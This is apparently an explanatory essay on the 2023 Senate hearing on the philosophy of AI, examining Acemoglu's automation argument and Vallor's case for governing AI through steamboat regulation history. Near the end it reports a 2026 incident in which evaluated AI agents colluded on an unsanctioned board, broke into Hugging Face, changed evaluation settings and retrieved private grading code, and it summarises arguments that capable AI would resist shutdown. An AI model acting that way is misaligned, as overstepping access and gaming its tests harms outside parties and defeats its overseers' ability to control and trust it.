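# The 2023 Senate Hearing on the Philosophy of AI and the Place of Humanists in AI Policy

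## What the committee asked, and who answered

On 8 November 2023 the US Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs (HSGAC) held a hearing titled "The Philosophy of AI: Learning from History, Shaping Our Future". Three professors testified: the economist Daron Acemoglu, the constitutional lawyer Margaret Hu and the philosopher Shannon Vallor. ChatGPT, which had made AI a household subject, had been out for less than a year. Senators wanted to know what earlier technologies, ethics and constitutional thought could teach Congress as it decided what to do about artificial intelligence. Only Vallor is a humanist in the usual sense, a scholar in a field such as philosophy or history, though Acemoglu and Hu also argue from history and political thought.

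### What a Senate hearing is for

At a hearing, a Senate committee questions invited speakers in public and publishes the record. The hearing decides nothing by itself, but committee members can use what they heard when they draft bills or press a federal agency to act. Some hearings are meant to lead directly to legislation. When Senator Richard Blumenthal opened a Judiciary subcommittee session on AI in July 2023, he said his goal was "to write real laws, enforceable laws", according to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). The November hearing had a less specific purpose.

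HSGAC is the Senate's chief oversight committee, and since 2003 it has had primary oversight of the Department of Homeland Security, according to its *Committee Membership* page. HSGAC's *Jurisdiction and Rules* gives it the broader duty of studying the efficiency, economy and effectiveness of every federal department and agency. So it deals with AI mostly as something the government buys and uses. The witnesses discussed much more than that. Acemoglu, for example, proposed a tax on digital advertising, which would have to go through a different committee.

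Witnesses testify in three ways. Each first files written testimony, with footnotes and as much argument as they like; Vallor's runs to at least sixteen pages. Each then reads an opening statement of about five minutes. Acemoglu ran out of time before reaching any policy proposals and had to leave them for the questions. Finally, the senators take turns questioning the witnesses for a few minutes each, and the witnesses improvise their answers under oath. The written testimony is therefore the place to find a witness's considered argument, and the answers show how the witness responded when challenged on it. After the November session, the record stayed open for another fifteen days for further statements and written questions.

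### The autumn of 2023

Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat and the committee's chairman, had been holding AI hearings all year. The first, on 8 March, covered risks and opportunities, and the second, in May, covered AI in government. A hearing on procurement followed on 14 September. Peters counted it as the third in the series, according to the transcript, HSGAC's *Governing AI Through Acquisition and Procurement* (2024). These sessions were practical. Peters had already helped pass a law requiring training for officials who buy AI, and he was now sponsoring a bill to give every federal agency a chief AI officer.

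Nine days before the philosophy hearing, President Biden signed an executive order on the "Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence". An executive order instructs federal agencies without a vote in Congress, but it cannot do everything a statute can. Vallor told the senators that the order set agencies to work on governing the government's own uses of AI. In her written testimony, she welcomed the order but found its means of enforcement weak, and asked Congress to supply better ones.

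Senator Jacky Rosen of Nevada reminded the witnesses that in the previous week several countries, including China, India and Japan, had signed what she called their first international agreement on AI. She didn't name it, but the description fits the Bletchley Declaration, issued at a summit in England on 1 November. Rosen thought the agreement was very broad, and wondered how much "safe and responsible" could mean when the countries had different values.

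### The July panel and the November panel

Three of the senators who spoke in November (Blumenthal, Josh Hawley and Jon Ossoff) had also attended the Judiciary subcommittee's session of 25 July, where the witnesses came from the technical side of the field. They were Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic; Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal, who helped develop deep learning, the method behind most current AI; and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley.

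Amodei warned that within two or three years AI systems might supply the missing know-how for large-scale biological attacks. Bengio worried most about losing control of AI more capable than people. Russell had spent most of a decade on that same problem, asking how people can forever keep power over entities more powerful than themselves. He said the difficulty starts with objectives. A system will pursue the goal it is given even if that goal is badly specified, just as King Midas got exactly what he wished for, and nobody even knows what goals large language models (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT) have. Many of the remedies the three proposed applied to AI systems or the firms that make them, such as tests before release, licences, independent audits, and a kill switch for any program that breaks into other computers or copies itself.

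The November witnesses started with AI's place in society. They asked who decides what AI is for, how it affects the people who live with it, and whether elected governments will keep final authority. Their focus differed from that of the July hearing, but not completely. In July, Blumenthal's first question was about election interference, and Hawley began by asking Amodei how much of Anthropic Google owned. Still, Blumenthal told the November panel that his subcommittee had paid less attention to labor than to deepfakes and impersonation.

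### Why Peters wanted philosophy

In *Chairman Peters Opening Statement As Prepared for Delivery*, Peters (2023) made the case for the hearing. He said the earlier sessions had been useful, but the response to AI could not consist of "piecemeal policy alone, or isolated technological 'fixes'". It also had to draw on history, democracy and values. He gave a reason for inviting each witness.

Acemoglu was there to discuss the Industrial Revolution, which brought mass production and with it monopolies, child labor, unsafe work and the weapons of two world wars, until trade unions and effective regulation kept the new industries in check. Peters asked what the equivalents of those checks are now. Vallor was there because Peters thought AI differed from the steam engine in an important way. Earlier machines mostly added to human strength, whereas AI affects the ability to understand ideas and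 make culture. Since AI tools carry the biases of their makers, somebody has to say which values the tools should serve. Hu was there to discuss the Constitution and how facial recognition and other surveillance tools affect privacy and due process.

This is a decent argument that AI raises historical, ethical and constitutional questions, but it doesn't show that answering them would change what a legislator does. Peters seems to have noticed this, because towards the end he reminded the witnesses that lawmakers have to reduce things to concrete actions, and asked each of them to name one.

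### The three witnesses

Acemoglu, an Institute Professor at MIT, studies how technology affects growth, wages and inequality. He had taken part in a Senate forum on AI and the workforce six days before the hearing. In *Written Testimony*, Acemoglu (2023) argued that AI could take a "pro-human" direction, making workers more capable and citizens better informed, but that it was heading toward automation and surveillance.

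Hu, a law professor at William & Mary, spent the first decade of her career in the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division. In *Testimony and Statement for the Record*, Hu (2023) warned that AI might come to compete with constitutional law, treating both as philosophies of government.

Vallor holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh, and has worked in the technology industry and advised public bodies in Britain. In *Testimony of Prof. Shannon Vallor*, Vallor (2023) argued that democracies can govern AI as they have governed other dangerous technologies. She also argued that the deeper danger is people losing faith in self-governance, the capacity to reason and judge how to live, alone and with fellow citizens.

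### How the session ran

Eight senators spoke. Two were Republicans, Hawley of Missouri and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. The fullest account is reporter Kelly Adkins's news story *Senate Homeland Security Committee Considers Philosophy of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), published with a transcript on Tech Policy Press. Johnson went first because he had to leave early. He mostly expressed doubt that people could control AI at all, and that "this dysfunctional place", meaning Congress, would find the right answers.

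Peters then told the witnesses they could run over time, saying professors usually like to expand on their answers, and invited them to talk among themselves. He put three of his questions to the whole panel: whether unfettered innovation solves our problems, what is missing from the debate among governments and lawmakers, and what the United States should do if it could do just one thing to make AI good for everyone.

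Any philosophy at the hearing came chiefly from the chairman and the witnesses, while the other senators mostly asked familiar policy questions. Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire raised the misuse of AI by hostile actors and China's export of surveillance tools. Laphonza Butler of California asked about wrongful arrests after faulty facial recognition. Blumenthal wanted Acemoglu to explain concretely how AI would help an electrician or a plumber, and Ossoff asked whether companies that hold personal data should owe their users a duty of care, as a trustee does. Rosen, a former programmer, asked when accuracy should come before efficiency.

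Hawley spent the first part of his time on a matter within the committee's jurisdiction but unrelated to AI. Whistleblowers had told his office that Homeland Security had pulled as many as 600 special agents off felony cases, including child exploitation cases, and sent them to the southern border for menial work. He entered into the record a letter asking the department's inspector general to investigate. He then asked Acemoglu where to draw the line on AI in hiring.

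Adkins mistakenly calls Johnson the ranking member, the minority party's senior senator on the committee. The official witness list, HSGAC's *The Philosophy of AI* (2023), names Rand Paul of Kentucky, and Acemoglu and Vallor addressed their written testimony to him. The mistake is understandable, since Johnson had stood in for Paul at the March hearing and Paul does not speak in the November transcript.

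The other error could mislead readers about the witnesses' views, because the transcript puts an answer by Hu under Acemoglu's name. When Peters asked what was missing from the debate, Hu replied that AI might be challenging the assumption that the rule of law comes before all other forms of power, and cited Article I of the Constitution, which gives Congress the power to legislate. The answer is hers, since Peters had just called on her, the argument matches her testimony, and Acemoglu's own reply follows straight after, with a reminder that he is an economist.

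### Does unfettered innovation solve our problems?

Peters said that "many influential people" believe technological innovation, if left alone, will solve all our problems and make everyone better off. Adkins compared this view to a manifesto that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen had recently published. All three witnesses rejected the view, though for different reasons.

Acemoglu said he knew of no evidence that people have ever invented a better process than the market for producing innovation, and he wasn't proposing central planning. But he argued that profit doesn't always line up with the social good, so competition can produce plenty of new technology without producing the kind that helps most people. Rules on how people use the finished product come too late to fix that. He wanted public priorities and government expertise to help set the research agenda, as he said Washington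 had done with antibiotics, computers and the internet.

Hu argued that in a constitutional democracy a good end does not justify every means of reaching it, and that the temptation to forget this grows with the appeal of the end, such as national security or better health. Law tends to react after the damage is done, but she thought that with AI, lawmakers should try to work out the likely harms and write rules beforehand.

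Vallor thought the trouble was that the word "innovation" had displaced "progress". Progress means measurable improvements in life expectancy, infant mortality, literacy or political equality, while innovation only requires a company to create a market for its product, often by changing things so that nobody can opt out. She said the United States has more advanced technology than any other country, yet many of those measures have been getting worse there.

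That last step is the weakest part of the exchange. Vallor gave no figures, and life expectancy can fall for reasons (an epidemic, drug deaths) that have little to do with how freely companies innovate. Her observation does count against the idea Peters had asked about, that technology is enough to make people better off, but it doesn't show that tighter rules would have done better. Hu's argument doesn't depend on such statistics, but it leaves out the risk that rules made before the harm occurs will miss it and get in the way of something useful. Acemoglu's answer is the most defensible, probably because it is the most modest.

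Peters had also made the question rather easy, because few people who favor light regulation think that innovation solves every problem. They more often argue that regulators know too little in a technology's early years and that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms. Acemoglu gave them some support later in the session. He told Ossoff that the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, had backfired and may have helped the largest companies, which can best afford to comply, but nobody followed up on the point.

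### Who was not there

The panel included no AI developer, no technical safety researcher, no defender of light regulation and, despite the hearing's subtitle, no professional historian, so nobody on it had a reason to dissent. Johnson came closest when he complained that government might fail to control AI, but he did not argue that it shouldn't try.

The panel had no safety researcher, so a clear disagreement among experts went untested. In her written testimony, Vallor called many claims of existential risk (the risk that AI causes human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) "wildly exaggerated and scientifically unsound", and criticized Bengio by name for an impoverished idea of what "superhuman" means. Acemoglu wrote that he did not expect artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people across most mental tasks) to be feasible within the next several decades.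 In July, Bengio had told senators that human-level AI might be only a few years away, though it might also take decades. Within fifteen weeks, the Senate heard two expert panels lean in opposite directions, but it did not hear them together. When Johnson asked about the warnings that AI could destroy humanity, Vallor answered by discussing economic inequality and the good record of past regulation.

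The historical evidence came from an economist, who described Britain's industrial century, and a philosopher, who drew on her doctoral student Bhargavi Ganesh's work on American steamboats. Both may be right, but a specialist on either period might have asked awkward questions that the senators weren't equipped to ask.

Some of these gaps look smaller across the whole series of hearings. September's five witnesses included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li and Devaki Raj, a former chief executive of the AI company CrowdAI. The chairman, Peters, also did not have sole control over who testified. In March, according to the transcript in HSGAC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he explained that the minority party may bring its own witness and that staff from both parties interview everyone. He said this during a dispute with Johnson, who wanted the psychologist Jordan Peterson to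 testify by video. Peters insisted that witnesses appear in person, and Johnson announced that Republicans would stay away. Peters offered Peterson a seat at a later AI hearing, but the November panel did not include him or anyone else who would have argued for leaving the industry alone.

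## Whether a society can choose the direction of a technology

Of the three witnesses, Acemoglu had the most to say about why the market won't produce the right kind of AI by itself. He shared the Nobel Prize in economics the following year, for work on how institutions affect prosperity. His argument at the hearing has four premises:

1. A technology can take over tasks that people already do, or it can create new tasks for them.
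2. The mix of the two decides whether workers share in the gains.
3. Cost-cutting, advertising revenue and the pursuit of AGI are pushing AI toward automation and surveillance.
4. Inequality and concentrated control of information weaken democracy.

Acemoglu concluded that government should help turn AI in a pro-human direction. This only follows if society can choose the mix of automation and new tasks. If computers could never have done much except replace clerks and machinists, there was no other direction to choose. He admitted in his written testimony that he wasn't certain on this point.

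### Automation and new tasks

Acemoglu's main example is Henry Ford's car factories. Ford brought in electrical machinery that automated some manual and craft work, which alone would have meant fewer workers per car. But the machinery also gave blue-collar workers new technical jobs, and production on that scale needed far more design, planning, inspection, quality control and office work, so employment in the industry grew. Acemoglu thinks the same happened across the American economy from the 1950s to the early 1970s, when automation was fast and wages rose for almost everyone.

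The economist Pascual Restrepo, his regular co-author, has helped him turn this into a model. In the version that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) set out in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, the basic wage of a group of workers is

w = (yΓ/ℓ)^(1/λ)

Here y is the economy's output, ℓ is the number of workers in the group, Γ is roughly the share of all tasks that the group performs, and λ measures how easily one task can replace another. Automation affects the wage in two opposing ways. Cheaper production raises y, which helps everyone, but Γ falls for workers whose tasks are taken over by machines. If the savings are small and the loss of tasks is large, these workers end up poorer even though the country is richer. New tasks for the group raise Γ again.

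In an earlier paper, Acemoglu and Restrepo tried to measure both job displacement and the creation of new work. The World Economic Forum (2020) reported that in industries that adopted automation, machines displaced 17% of jobs between 1947 and 1987, and new kinds of work made up for the loss. Between 1987 and 2016, machines displaced another 16%, but new work replaced only 10%, according to Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*. Because the later period is eleven years shorter, these figures mean that automation sped up somewhat, while the creation of new work slowed.

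### How much of American inequality automation explains

The wage figures Acemoglu gave the senators come from a 2022 paper with Restrepo, *Automation, Tasks and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality*. They divided American workers into 500 groups by education, sex, age, race and whether they were born in the country, and followed each group's average wages from 1980 to 2016. They estimated how many of a group's tasks machines had taken over from how much routine work its members did in industries that were automating quickly. The groups that lost the most tasks had the worst wage outcomes, and real wages fell in many of them. Acemoglu told the committee that automation accounts for more than half, and perhaps three quarters, of the surge in wage inequality, and for 80% of the rise in the college premium, the extra pay that graduates earn.

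The first of those claims needs a qualifier, because the 2022 paper compares the average wages of different groups and so can't explain why two people of the same age, sex and education earn different amounts. This limit matters because of an objection the labor economist Lawrence Mishel makes in *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, published by the Economic Policy Institute, a left-leaning think tank. Mishel calculates that roughly 60% of the growth in wage inequality took place within education groups. Acemoglu and Restrepo use narrower groups, so differences between their groups probably account for more than the remaining 40%. Still, they later estimated that automation explains 52% of the rise in inequality between groups, which would be more than half of the total rise only if almost nothing changed within groups.

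Mishel also objects to the timing. The college premium grew by about 1.00 log points a year (roughly one percent) from 1979 to 2000, but by only 0.13 a year from 2000 to 2019. Over the same two periods, growth in the gap between high earners (the 95th percentile) and the median sped up from 0.76 to 1.00 points a year. In a journal version, *How automation and skill gaps fail to explain wage suppression* (2022), Mishel concludes that automation has not been a significant cause since the mid-1990s.

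Acemoglu and Restrepo find that automation narrows pay gaps within the groups of workers it affects, because firms automate the better-paid jobs first. Workers between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay in their own group lose the most. This fits the trend among people without degrees, whose pay gaps stopped widening in the 1990s. The gaps among graduates kept growing, so something else must have widened them.

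Other critics point to different causes. The ITIF (2021), a Washington think tank that generally opposes limits on automation, pointed out that the divergence in Acemoglu's data starts in 1981, when Ronald Reagan took office, unions were weakening and low-skilled immigration was rising. The 2022 paper accounts for the decline of unions, and the later one for minimum wages, and the link between lost tasks and lost pay remains. Statistics of this kind may not fully separate the causes, though, since a firm may be able to automate a plant only because the union there is weak.

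### Did computers have to turn out this way?

Acemoglu gave two reasons to think that firms neglected new tasks by choice. First, countries whose institutions favored workers used similar technology in more worker-friendly ways. Second, the productivity gains from computers have been disappointing, which would be odd if firms had automated only where machines did the job much better.

His later work with Restrepo offers a mechanism for the second point. Some jobs pay more than their holders could earn elsewhere, because of bargaining, licensing rules or custom. A firm that automates such a job saves the whole wage, but the economy gains only the difference between the machine's cost and what the worker can produce in another job. Firms therefore have a reason to automate even when society gains little or loses. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation's cost savings raised American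 productivity by 3% between 1980 and 2016, and that this misdirected automation wiped out 60–90% of the gain. Their estimate is a good reason to think firms automated too much, but weaker evidence that better technologies were available.

As a longer historical example, Acemoglu told the senators that the first hundred years of Britain's Industrial Revolution were "simply awful" for working people. Real incomes stagnated, hours lengthened, and epidemics and pollution shortened lives. Early machines mostly served to automate work and control workers, who had almost no institutions to protect them. Conditions improved after 1850, when, by his account, technology turned toward making workers more productive. Britain also extended the vote between 1867 and 1928, legalized trade unions, repealed the "master and servant" laws that made it hard to quit a job, cleaned up its cities and set up mass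 schooling.

The first of those suffrage reforms came seventeen years after the improvement he describes began, so the reforms can't have started it, though they may have sustained it. In his testimony, he also doesn't name any British machine or industry that changed course.

Economic historians disagree about whether wages stagnated. Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson argued in 1983 that workers' real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. Charles Feinstein's *Pessimism Perpetuated* (1998) is much closer to Acemoglu's view and estimates that working-class living standards rose by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Robert Allen's *Engels' Pause* (2009) accepts that wages stagnated in the first half of the nineteenth century but explains it differently. Allen thinks new technology raised the demand for capital, profits grew at labor's expense, and those profits paid for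 the investment that eventually raised wages. If Allen is right, much of the hardship came with industrial growth, and a more democratic Britain could have avoided less of it than Acemoglu suggests, though it could still have shortened the working day or built sewers sooner.

### What pushes AI toward automation

Acemoglu blames three pressures for AI's current direction. Companies facing competition cut costs and pay too little attention to what their employees could contribute in the long run. The largest technology firms make their money from automation tools or from advertising, which rewards them for collecting data and holding people's attention. Engineers measure progress by whether a machine matches a human rather than by how useful it is to people. He told Peters that this last influence is underrated. Anyone who sets out to build autonomous machines as intelligent as people will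 naturally expect them to do people's jobs, with less need for human judgment or control.

His direct evidence on AI was thin in 2023. In the late 2010s, workplaces with many tasks that AI could automate adopted it fastest and cut back their hiring at the same time. This evidence predates ChatGPT and doesn't show what firms would do with a tool that can also explain, advise and teach.

Acemoglu relied on several separate findings for automation's effect on democracy. American districts that lost the most business to Chinese imports became more polarized, and so did places where robots reduced employment and wages. Across many countries, high inequality is associated with weaker support for democracy. These results make it plausible that automation could damage politics, although the first is about trade and none is about AI. He also gave examples of information technology having opposite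 political effects. The printing press helped pamphleteers in the English Civil War, but also helped Thomas Cromwell centralize power for Henry VIII. Taiwan has used digital tools to draw citizens into policymaking, while China uses them for censorship. Acemoglu takes these examples as a sign that people decide how an information technology affects politics. That seems right, but he conceded that the evidence on generative AI is not conclusive.

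Even sympathetic readers have found the alternative hard to picture. *For The Economist, Mentioning Workers' Interests Is Heresy* (2026), a defense of Acemoglu in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls his proposals "all too vague". At the hearing, he was most specific when senators asked him about particular jobs.

### Graduates and electricians

Ron Johnson thought AI threatened college graduates most, because machines can learn much faster than they can. Wisconsin employers, meanwhile, couldn't find enough people for manufacturing and the trades. Acemoglu agreed that the country had undervalued skilled trades, but he doubted the prediction about graduates. He said people had predicted the same of earlier technologies, but firms had mostly automated lower-skilled jobs. They don't automate managers' jobs, he argued, because managers have power. AI might replace people who write advertisements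 or do IT security, but those people would then compete for worse-paid office jobs, and the burden would fall on workers with less education.

In a later paper, he and Restrepo treat that last step as a "ripple effect". A group that loses tasks competes harder for the work other groups do, which affects those groups' pay. EPI offers some support for this, reporting that new graduates' wages slumped in the 2000s and that many young graduates took jobs that didn't require a degree.

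But this record can't settle the argument with Johnson. Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimates end in 2016, before language models could draft a report or write a program, and Johnson argued that AI would be different because it learns what graduates learn. The two predictions are also compatible, since graduates could lose work first, as Johnson feared, while the pay of less educated workers falls furthest, as Acemoglu expected. Testing this would require tracking the displaced graduates and the pay of the people they then compete with.

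Blumenthal then asked how AI could help an electrician. Acemoglu described an electrician of middling skill who meets an unfamiliar fault and has to go away and research it. An AI system that drew on similar cases could suggest a repair on the spot. The best electricians would gain little, since they could already solve the problem, so the tool would narrow pay gaps as well as raise output. Blumenthal pointed out that AI systems reportedly made things up between 3% and 27% of the time, and said a plumber with the higher error rate would be fired. Acemoglu agreed that ChatGPT wasn't reliable enough, but called the problem "very easy to deal with" by training models on better information. He gave no example of a model that had been fixed this way.

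### Helping teachers

His other example was the classroom. He said companies were promoting AI for automated grading and teaching, when many pupils fall behind because no teacher has time to work with them individually. Existing AI could identify during a lesson which pupils were stuck and on what, and suggest that the teacher take two or three of them aside and explain it differently. Diagnosing and helping pupils this way would be a new task for teachers, and schools would need more and better-trained teachers to do it.

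Acemoglu still uses the example of a tool that predicts pupils' difficulties for the teacher. It appears in Huxiu's *阿西莫格鲁：AI不会迅速取代多数工作，应以员工为中心而非全面自动化* (2026), a Chinese translation of an essay he published in July 2026.

He told the senators that personalized teaching has been shown to help pupils who have fallen behind. This evidence supports the teaching but does not yet show that the software helps. The tool would save the time it takes to find out who is stuck, but somebody would still have to teach those two or three pupils while the rest of the class waits. It would save a school little money, which may be one reason companies preferred to sell automated grading.

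### What depends on the AGI forecast

As of December 2026, Acemoglu's doubt that AGI was feasible within several decades looks much too cautious. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, less than two years after the hearing.

Acemoglu's main argument now concerns AI's reliability. In the July essay that Huxiu carried, he calls AI's results in coding and radiology impressive but confined to laboratory conditions. He argues that automating entire jobs is still far off and that AI may fully replace less than 5% of work in the next ten years. He also notes that the gains have yet to appear in productivity statistics. To show how long that can take, he cites Dragon NaturallySpeaking, a dictation program that was already 95% accurate in 1997. Consumers gained little from it over the next twenty years because of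 corporate takeovers, a poor choice of market and compatibility problems. Those troubles had little to do with how well the software recognized speech, so the example is better evidence of slow adoption than of weak technology. In August, *The Economist* attacked his work, including a 2024 forecast of small productivity gains. In response, he conceded that the forecast had missed "agentic AI", systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Nobel laureate Acemoğlu calls The Economist critique 'hit piece'*.

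In October Acemoglu granted that current models have impressive capabilities, but called them "distorted intelligence" that may break down as people demand more of them. The economist Joshua Gans (2026), who collected their debate in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*, replied that a system can be both superintelligent and distorted. Gans also objected to Acemoglu's proposal to confine AI to safe domains, because it would stop people from experimenting and leave discovery to a few. This is a problem for the pro-human direction generally, because officials choosing among AI projects won't know in advance which will create good jobs, just as nobody knew which uses of electricity would. Acemoglu answers that democratic institutions, and not experts alone, should direct a technology this important, but that leaves open how they would recognize the right choice.

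Much of his argument holds even if his forecast about AGI is wrong. The evidence on American wages and British factories is about the past. Firms will want to cut costs and sell advertising whether AGI is near or far, and a few companies' control of AI would be more dangerous to democracy if the AI were very capable. A wrong forecast would do more to weaken his claim that AGI is a distraction, although AGI could be achievable and still be a bad goal to pursue.

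The forecast matters most for his remedy, because new tasks raise wages only if employers need people to do them. Ford's machines couldn't inspect a car or plan a production line, so Ford had to hire people who could. If AI can learn each new task as soon as someone invents it, and do it for less than a person would accept, then creating tasks won't protect workers' pay. Workers would need another way to share in the proceeds, such as through taxes or part ownership of the machines.

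## Whether AI can be governed, and what governing it protects

Any plan to steer AI, including Acemoglu's, needs a government that can steer it. Johnson doubted that Congress could. Vallor thought this kind of doubt was the main danger.

Her argument starts from the democratic principle that free people must not be subject to powers that determine their basic liberties and opportunities if they have no say over those powers, can't see them and can't hold them to account. She argues that much AI is now such a power and that governments have barely begun to govern it. They could, because they have governed dangerous and poorly understood technologies before. But talk of superhuman machines makes people less confident in their own judgment and less willing to try. She concludes that democracies are able to govern AI but lack the political will, and that they risk losing the habit of governing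 themselves.

Vallor uses "AI" to mean only the systems that affect people's liberties and opportunities, such as those that help decide who gets hired, who gets bail or whom to investigate for benefit fraud. AI is therefore, by definition, a power of the kind she describes. She slightly overstates her claim that nobody governs it, since she also says that existing laws often apply but nobody enforces them. One of her examples is Cruise, which tested driverless taxis on public roads. But California's Department of Motor Vehicles did suspend Cruise's taxis, apparently because the company had concealed evidence about a car that dragged a pedestrian.

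She blames legislators rather than the companies, which she thinks follow whatever incentives they have. She wrote that if a dog chases a child on a bicycle, she blames the owner who didn't leash it, and she sees legislators as the owners.

### Exploding boilers

Vallor's fullest example of successful governance is the American steamboat, a case from Bhargavi Ganesh's research. In *Reframing Governance as Innovation*, Ganesh treats the steamboat as an earlier technology that seemed ungovernable. Ganesh wrote *If It Ain't Broke Don't Fix It* with Vallor and Stuart Anderson, a professor of informatics. According to the Centre for Technomoral Futures' *CTMF PhD student receives Best Paper award at We Robot 2022 conference*, the paper argues that regulation takes trial and error and that governments already have many of the tools they need for AI.

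Boilers often exploded, and the people who ran them didn't know why. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of 3,270 American deaths between 1816 and 1848. One popular theory was that water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen blew up. In 1830 an explosion on the *Helen McGregor* killed about 60 people near Memphis, and the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a scientific society in Philadelphia, to investigate. Its researchers experimented for five years, even blowing up boilers in a quarry, and disproved the hydrogen theory. Few people on the rivers heard about the findings, because the institute printed only 500 copies of the report outside its own journal.

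In 1838, after all four boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* blew up at Cincinnati and killed about 150 people, Congress passed a law requiring inspections. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, explains that the law left each inspector to decide what "safe" meant. Local judges appointed the inspectors and struggled to find qualified people with no financial interest in the trade. An inspector's only pay was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and even a careful look at a boiler couldn't show whether it would hold.

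Seven explosions killed more than seven hundred people in the eight months before Congress tried again, according to the encyclopedia entry *Steamboat Act of 1852*. The 1852 law was much stricter, but only for passenger steamers, and freight boats, ferries and tugboats stayed under the old rules. Inspectors had to fill each passenger steamer's boilers with water every year and raise them to one and a half times their working pressure. Pilots and engineers needed licences, and one safety valve had to be in a locked case so the crew couldn't tamper with it.

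Local officials still enforced the law, some of them badly. In 1865 the *Sultana* left Vicksburg with a poorly repaired boiler and more than 2,400 passengers, mostly Union soldiers just released from Confederate prison camps. According to the U.S. Coast Guard, the man who had patched the boiler said the captain was in too much of a hurry for a proper repair. The boat exploded near Memphis, and more than 1,700 people died. In 1871 Congress extended the law to all steam vessels, put a central office in Washington in charge of inspection, set uniform qualifications for inspectors, and let them limit the number of passengers.

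Langlois and colleagues compared the number of explosions with the distance people travelled to find out whether the laws worked. The 1838 law had no measurable effect. If the trend before 1852 had continued, there would have been 9.5 explosions per billion person-miles in 1853 and 3.7 in 1860. The actual rate was about 2.2 in both years, while passenger traffic grew by more than a third between 1852 and 1860. But the explosion rate had already fallen by more than 90% between 1825 and 1851, as builders improved pumps and gauges. Langlois and colleagues suggest that federal research on boilers may have improved safety more than federal rules did.

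This supports Vallor's main point. Congress got it wrong, tried again and made a dangerous machine safer without ruining the industry. But her description of "bold, quick steps" is too generous. Bills failed in 1824 and 1832, and Congress took fourteen years to replace the bad 1838 law with a better one. Johnson could have used the same history to argue that Congress is slow.

Others have drawn different lessons from the steamboat. A policy brief by the James Madison Institute (2026) holds that America did well by deploying technology first, measuring the harm and regulating afterwards, though it concedes that people were hurt. *Boiler Wrecks* uses the vagueness of the 1838 law to criticize a California AI bill, vetoed in 2024, that would have left important details to a future board. The Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) objects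 to trying to head off a technology's problems early, arguing that people who look back at old technologies credit their predecessors with foresight they couldn't have had. That objection counts more against Hu, who wanted rules in place before the harm, than against Vallor, who expects mistakes. The steamboat shows that governing a poorly understood technology is possible, but it doesn't show how early Congress should start.

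### Johnson's objection

At the hearing, Vallor told Johnson that flying was alarmingly dangerous in the 1960s and is now safer than driving because of regulation. Johnson replied that "regulating transportation devices is completely different" from regulating something that learns and may become self-aware. Vallor agreed that nobody could copy the rules for aviation, but said nobody needed to. She said governments could keep adjusting incentives and powers until they got the results they wanted, as they had every time before. Acemoglu partly agreed with Johnson that AI is much harder to regulate than earlier technologies, though he put much of the blame on the industry's fixation on general intelligence.

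Vallor's reply is a good answer to the idea that a new kind of machine makes all past experience useless, but a weaker one to the rest of what Johnson said. Incentives affect owners, engineers and companies, and they affect a machine only if those people can control it. Trial and error works only if a society can survive the mistakes and the tests measure what they are supposed to.

An incident in July 2026 shows that AI systems can interfere with their own testing. OpenAI was evaluating the hacking abilities of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined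 the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. Five agents also ran commands on OpenAI's own research computers, changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026).

Still, people at OpenAI had designed the test and chosen the safeguards. In November California sued the company, arguing that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (November 2026). Vallor had this kind of pressure in mind. It may well make companies contain their systems more carefully, but they still may not know how to contain much more capable ones.

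### Are the gravest risks exaggerated?

Vallor dismisses many existential risks as exaggerated and unsound, but she gives less support for this than for the rest of her testimony. She says she won't use the testimony to argue against AI "doomerism", and mostly objects to the word "superhuman". She points out that a machine that outperforms people at a wide range of tasks still has no conscience, sense of justice or capacity for love.

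The complaint about the word is reasonable, but it doesn't answer what Russell and Bengio told senators in July. Their worry requires only a very capable system with a goal its makers didn't intend. Russell has long argued that almost any goal gives such a system a reason to avoid being switched off. If it is also better than people at planning and breaking into computers, people may not be able to stop it. The argument doesn't depend on the machine being wise or having feelings, and a machine without a conscience would be more worrying.

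The Hugging Face break-in confirms a modest part of this. Agents pursued something nobody had asked them to pursue, and got past barriers by working together. That is far short of human extinction, and even researchers who take that possibility seriously disagree about how near it is. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, September 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, personally put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% but judged current models low-risk. No track record can support such a number, so Vallor may be right that some of these estimates are exaggerated. But after the break-in, it is hard to keep calling the worry about control unsound.

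She also argues that even if AI is a grave threat to humanity, the worst response would be to accept that nobody can govern it. She is answering companies that want governments to leave safety to them, and she quotes John Locke's remark about people who guard against polecats and foxes but think it safe "to be devoured by lions". Her argument is a good answer to those companies, but Bengio and Russell were asking the Senate for more regulation.

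The choice of governance also depends on whether she is right about the risk. Someone worried about unfair benefit decisions will want officials to check how a system affects people's rights, while someone worried about losing control of AI will want limits on what laboratories may build and how they run it. Vallor's proposals mostly address the first problem.

### Handing decisions to machines

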